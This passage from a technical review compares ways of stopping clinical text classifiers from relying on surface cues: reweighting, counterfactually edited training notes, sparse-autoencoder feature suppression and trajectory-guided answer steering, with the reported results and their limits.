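w = P(y) P(c) / P(y, c).

In the example of the two doctors, each of Dr A's 90 pneumonia notes gets a weight of 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56, and each of Dr A's 10 other notes gets 0.25/0.05, or 5. Each combination of doctor and diagnosis then has a total weight of 50, so style no longer predicts the diagnosis. But the 20 unusual notes now carry half the total weight, and the effective sample size, usually calculated as (Σw)² / Σw², falls from 200 to about 72. It falls further when the correlation between style and diagnosis is stronger.

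Augmentation avoids this loss but adds a different error. Feder and colleagues derive an upper bound on the classifier's error that, in outline, has four parts:

error ≤ error on the augmented notes + sampling error + average distance between estimated and real notes + λ.

The sampling error shrinks as 1/√N. The third part doesn't shrink with more patients, because it depends on how well the estimates imitate each caregiver. The last part, λ, disappears when the estimates are perfect. So augmentation should do better when data are scarce and the edits are decent, but reweighting should overtake it with enough data.

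They checked this with simulated data for eight caregivers, making the edits worse by moving each example only part of the way from one caregiver's style to another's. With 600 training examples and a strong correlation, augmentation still beat reweighting when the edits went about 20% of the way. With larger training sets, reweighting did better than augmentation with these poor edits. Edits that went about 30% of the way gave the best accuracy in that second experiment, 84.9%, compared with 93.4% for a classifier that saw only the intended content.

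That is encouraging, but the failed edits in these figures are fairly harmless because they change the style too little and leave the clinical content unchanged. An edit that deletes a mention of the patient's hypertension puts a wrongly labeled note into the training data, and the simulation provides little evidence about how many such errors a classifier can tolerate.

### The dispute over answer-changing edits

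Most research on training with edited text has used answer-changing edits, and its results conflict.

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) used the natural language inference pairs that accompanied the edited film reviews. They trained RoBERTa separately on 1,700 original pairs, on the same pairs plus edited copies (8,300 in all), and on 8,300 unedited pairs, then tested each version on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from other kinds of text.

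Adding the edited copies to the 1,700 originals helped, but no more than adding the same number of ordinary pairs would have. One likely reason is that the edited set was more repetitive, with only 42,500 different four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the unedited set. Huang and colleagues argue that if an edit takes as long to write as a new example, there is no obvious reason to collect edits as training data. They still recommend edits for testing.

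*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains how such edits can do harm. For example, an X-ray finding and a fever may both be evidence of pneumonia. If every editor changes only the X-ray finding, fever will appear equally often with and without pneumonia in the training data, and the model will learn to ignore fever as if it were a surface cue.

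They work this out for a linear model in which the intended content and the cue are equally informative. Let a be the share of the intended content's signal that the edits cover. Under their stated assumptions, the error relative to an ideal model is 1/6 without edits and

(1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

with them. Complete edits (a = 1) bring the error to zero. The two errors are equal at a = 1/2, so edits that cover less than half of the signal do more harm than good. (The paper puts the threshold at 0.767, but the formula above, which follows from its assumptions, gives one half.)

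To see whether this happens with real text, Joshi and He sorted the edited sentence pairs by type of edit and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time, using 1,400 examples each time. The table shows percentage accuracy on different types of test edit.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Number changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
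| Word replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |

Each model did best on the type of edit it had trained on and worse than the unedited baseline on the others. A developer who tested the last model only on new insertions would report a four-point gain and miss a 14-point loss on negations. Training on more types of edit improved accuracy on MNLI with the same total number of examples.

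The edits also strengthened negation as a cue for contradiction. Words like "not" were already more common in contradictions in the original pairs, and editors often added such words to create a contradiction. On test pairs where a negation word was misleading, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 49.6%. Huang and colleagues had found the same weakness. If a clinical editor always creates the label "none" by writing "Denies drug use", a model could learn to predict "none" wherever "denies" appears.

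*Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020), from the group that had edited the film reviews, takes the other side. It argues that a model uses cues even when the intended content is in the text because the model detects that content imperfectly.

In their simplest model, a common cause influences both the intended content x₁ and the cue x₂, and only x₁ determines the label. If all the effects and variances are 1, and the model sees x₁ with added noise of variance v, a regression gives them the weights

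x₁: 3 / (3 + 2v)  x₂: v / (3 + 2v).

With no noise, the weights on x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0, so the cue has no effect. With v = 3, the weights are equal. An answer-changing edit sets x₁ directly, which breaks its link with x₂ and removes any reason to give the cue weight, however noisy x₁ is. This argument assumes the editor changes x₁ as a whole. Joshi and He's argument applies when the editor changes only part of x₁, so the two are compatible.

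Kaushik and colleagues also report that classifiers trained on the half-edited set of 3,400 film reviews did better on other kinds of text than classifiers trained on 3,400 original reviews. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 83.3% on Amazon reviews, from 72.6% to 82.8% on Twitter posts and from 84.3% to 86.6% on Yelp reviews. Three other types of classifier also improved on all three.

Edits may have helped with reviews and not with sentence pairs because opinions in reviews depend heavily on words like "great" and "awful". Editors tend to change these words, so their edits probably cover most of the intended content. Two sentences can contradict each other in far more ways. The amount of data may matter too, since Joshi and He found a benefit on MNLI only below about 2,000 examples. The benefit may also shrink with better models. In their tests, edits raised accuracy on MNLI by half a point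 for BERT, which is within the noise, but lowered it by almost four points for RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text.

Training on edited notes probably suits some clinical tasks better than others. Drug status usually depends on one or two statements, as the opinion in a review does. A diagnosis can depend on symptoms, examination, scans and laboratory results, so edits that always change the same one of these are likely to backfire.

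### Suppressing features inside the model

Two methods from 2026 try to reduce reliance on surface cues without edited notes. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, August 2026) presents the first, concept-guided fine-tuning. It uses sparse autoencoders, which Ahsan and Wallace used to find a feature for race.

Mu and Chen trained autoencoders for two small clinical models, ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer, on 200,000 MIMIC notes. A Gemini model looked at the ten passages that activated each feature most and described what it responded to. It did this three times. If it said every time that a feature reflected formatting or the blanks left by removed identifiers, and had nothing to do with mortality, the feature went on a list for suppression. During fine-tuning, the method subtracts these features from the activity h at each token:

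h̃ = h − Σⱼ zⱼ wⱼ,

where zⱼ is the strength of listed feature j and wⱼ is its direction. The later layers then have to learn the task without them.

The task was to predict from a discharge note whether the patient would die within 30 days of leaving hospital. About 3.7% of the 49,832 notes belonged to patients who died in that period. Suppression raised the F1 score from 0.260 to 0.296 in one set-up with ClinicalBERT, and from 0.203 to 0.323 in one with Clinical-Longformer.

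These gains are smaller than they appear. The researchers calculated the F1 scores by counting a patient as high-risk when the predicted probability exceeded 50%. When they instead chose the best threshold for each model, none of the eight main comparisons showed a significant improvement in F1. The area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold, didn't improve significantly in any of the eight either. A third measure, how well the model ranks patients by risk, improved significantly in four.

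The clearest improvement was in the predicted probabilities, which became more accurate in seven of the eight comparisons. But they were poor to begin with because the training gave extra weight to deaths, and a standard recalibration might have improved them as much. The best suppressed model had a Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better) of 0.051, while giving every patient the average risk would score about 0.035.

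One control supports the method's premise. Suppressing formatting features improved ClinicalBERT, while suppressing the same number of mortality-related features made it worse. However, deleting the visible formatting from the notes before training worked nearly as well in one set-up. Mu and Chen also tested the models on MIMIC-III, but those notes come from the same hospital, and Mu and Chen don't present this as a test of a new setting. Nobody has yet used edited pairs to check whether formatting changes still affect the predictions of models whose formatting features were suppressed.

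### Steering answers by how they form

The second method, trajectory-guided steering, changes neither the notes nor the model's weights. Sakib and colleagues published it in October 2026. At each layer of the model, they read off how strongly it favours "yes" over "no", as if it had to answer at that point. They compare this margin at an intermediate layer with the margin at the last layer and apply one of three rules:

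- If the two layers favour different answers, leave the answer alone.
- If they agree and the preference has grown by more than a set amount, push the answer further in that direction.
- If they agree on "yes" but the preference has hardly grown, push towards "no".

If the margin in favour of "yes" is 1.0 at the intermediate layer, the method with its main settings adds 1.0 when the final margin is 2.0 and subtracts 1.0 when the final margin is 1.2. The method reads the internal layers but changes only the scores of the answer words. It can be applied without knowing what the cue is.

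On the benchmark of sixteen diseases in discharge summaries, steering Llama-3.1-8B corrected 17.7% of its errors and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. The net gain was 201 correct answers out of roughly 17,200, or a little over one percentage point. Prompting the model to stick to clinical findings lowered accuracy overall.

The team also asked each question twice, once describing the patient as a man and once as a woman. The share of summaries on which the answer changed fell from 25.1% to 21.5%. It fell most for hypertension (53.5% to 38.0%) and diabetes (35.1% to 21.5%), and rose by more than three percentage points for two other diseases.

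This test is flawed because it gives the gender in a sentence after the summary but leaves the summary unchanged, so one of the two versions usually contradicts the record. It also lacks a matched paraphrase baseline. The paper's own check on wording suggests that this matters, since rephrasing the instructions without steering lowered the rate from 25.1% to 21.2%, slightly more than steering alone did. Steering with the rephrased instructions lowered it further, to 16.1%, so steering seems to have an effect beyond that of rephrasing.

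The drug-status task is a better test because its edit removes real mentions of alcohol and smoking from the notes. Removing them changed 31.7% of Llama's answers without steering and 16.8% with it. Steering also corrected 78.9% of the errors but made 2.7% of the correct answers wrong. The weaker steering settings did more harm than good on this task. When the researchers chose the settings on 30% of the notes and tested on the rest, the result was positive in all 200 random splits.

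Steering gave smaller net gains on two other datasets, one on clinical trial eligibility and one on biomedical abstracts. It also worked on the disease benchmark with Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B.

### Small classifiers and current models

All the evidence in these studies on training with edited text comes from small classifiers. The other methods reach only somewhat larger models.

| Study | Models | Trained on edited data? |
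|---|---|---|
| Feder and colleagues | PubMED BERT, word-count classifier | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues | RoBERTa | Yes |
| Joshi and He | BERT, RoBERTa | Yes |
| Kaushik and colleagues | BERT and simpler classifiers | Yes |
| Mu and Chen | ClinicalBERT, Clinical-Longformer | No, suppressed features |
| Sakib and colleagues | Open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | No, steered answers |

Larger models can also need such training. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on reviews in which any mention of ambiance went with a high rating. The model learned the cue and lost accuracy when the test reversed the link. When the training prompt told the model to rely on the cue, the best version of that prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy. One plausible reason is that the model then ties the cue to the instruction instead of using it generally. This method needs no edited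 copies, but someone has to know the cue beforehand.

Edited copies may not help a large model as much as they helped PubMED BERT. The comparison of BERT and RoBERTa suggests they would help less, though it involves just two models and one task. To test this directly, researchers could fine-tune a current model on discharge summaries with edited copies and a second on the same number of unedited summaries, then compare them on a new cue, a new kind of edit and a new hospital.

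Many hospitals could use only some of these methods. Suppressing features and reading a model's layers require access to its internal activity, which companies that sell closed models generally don't provide. Fine-tuning a closed model, where the company allows it, requires sending the company the notes, which rules on patient data may forbid.
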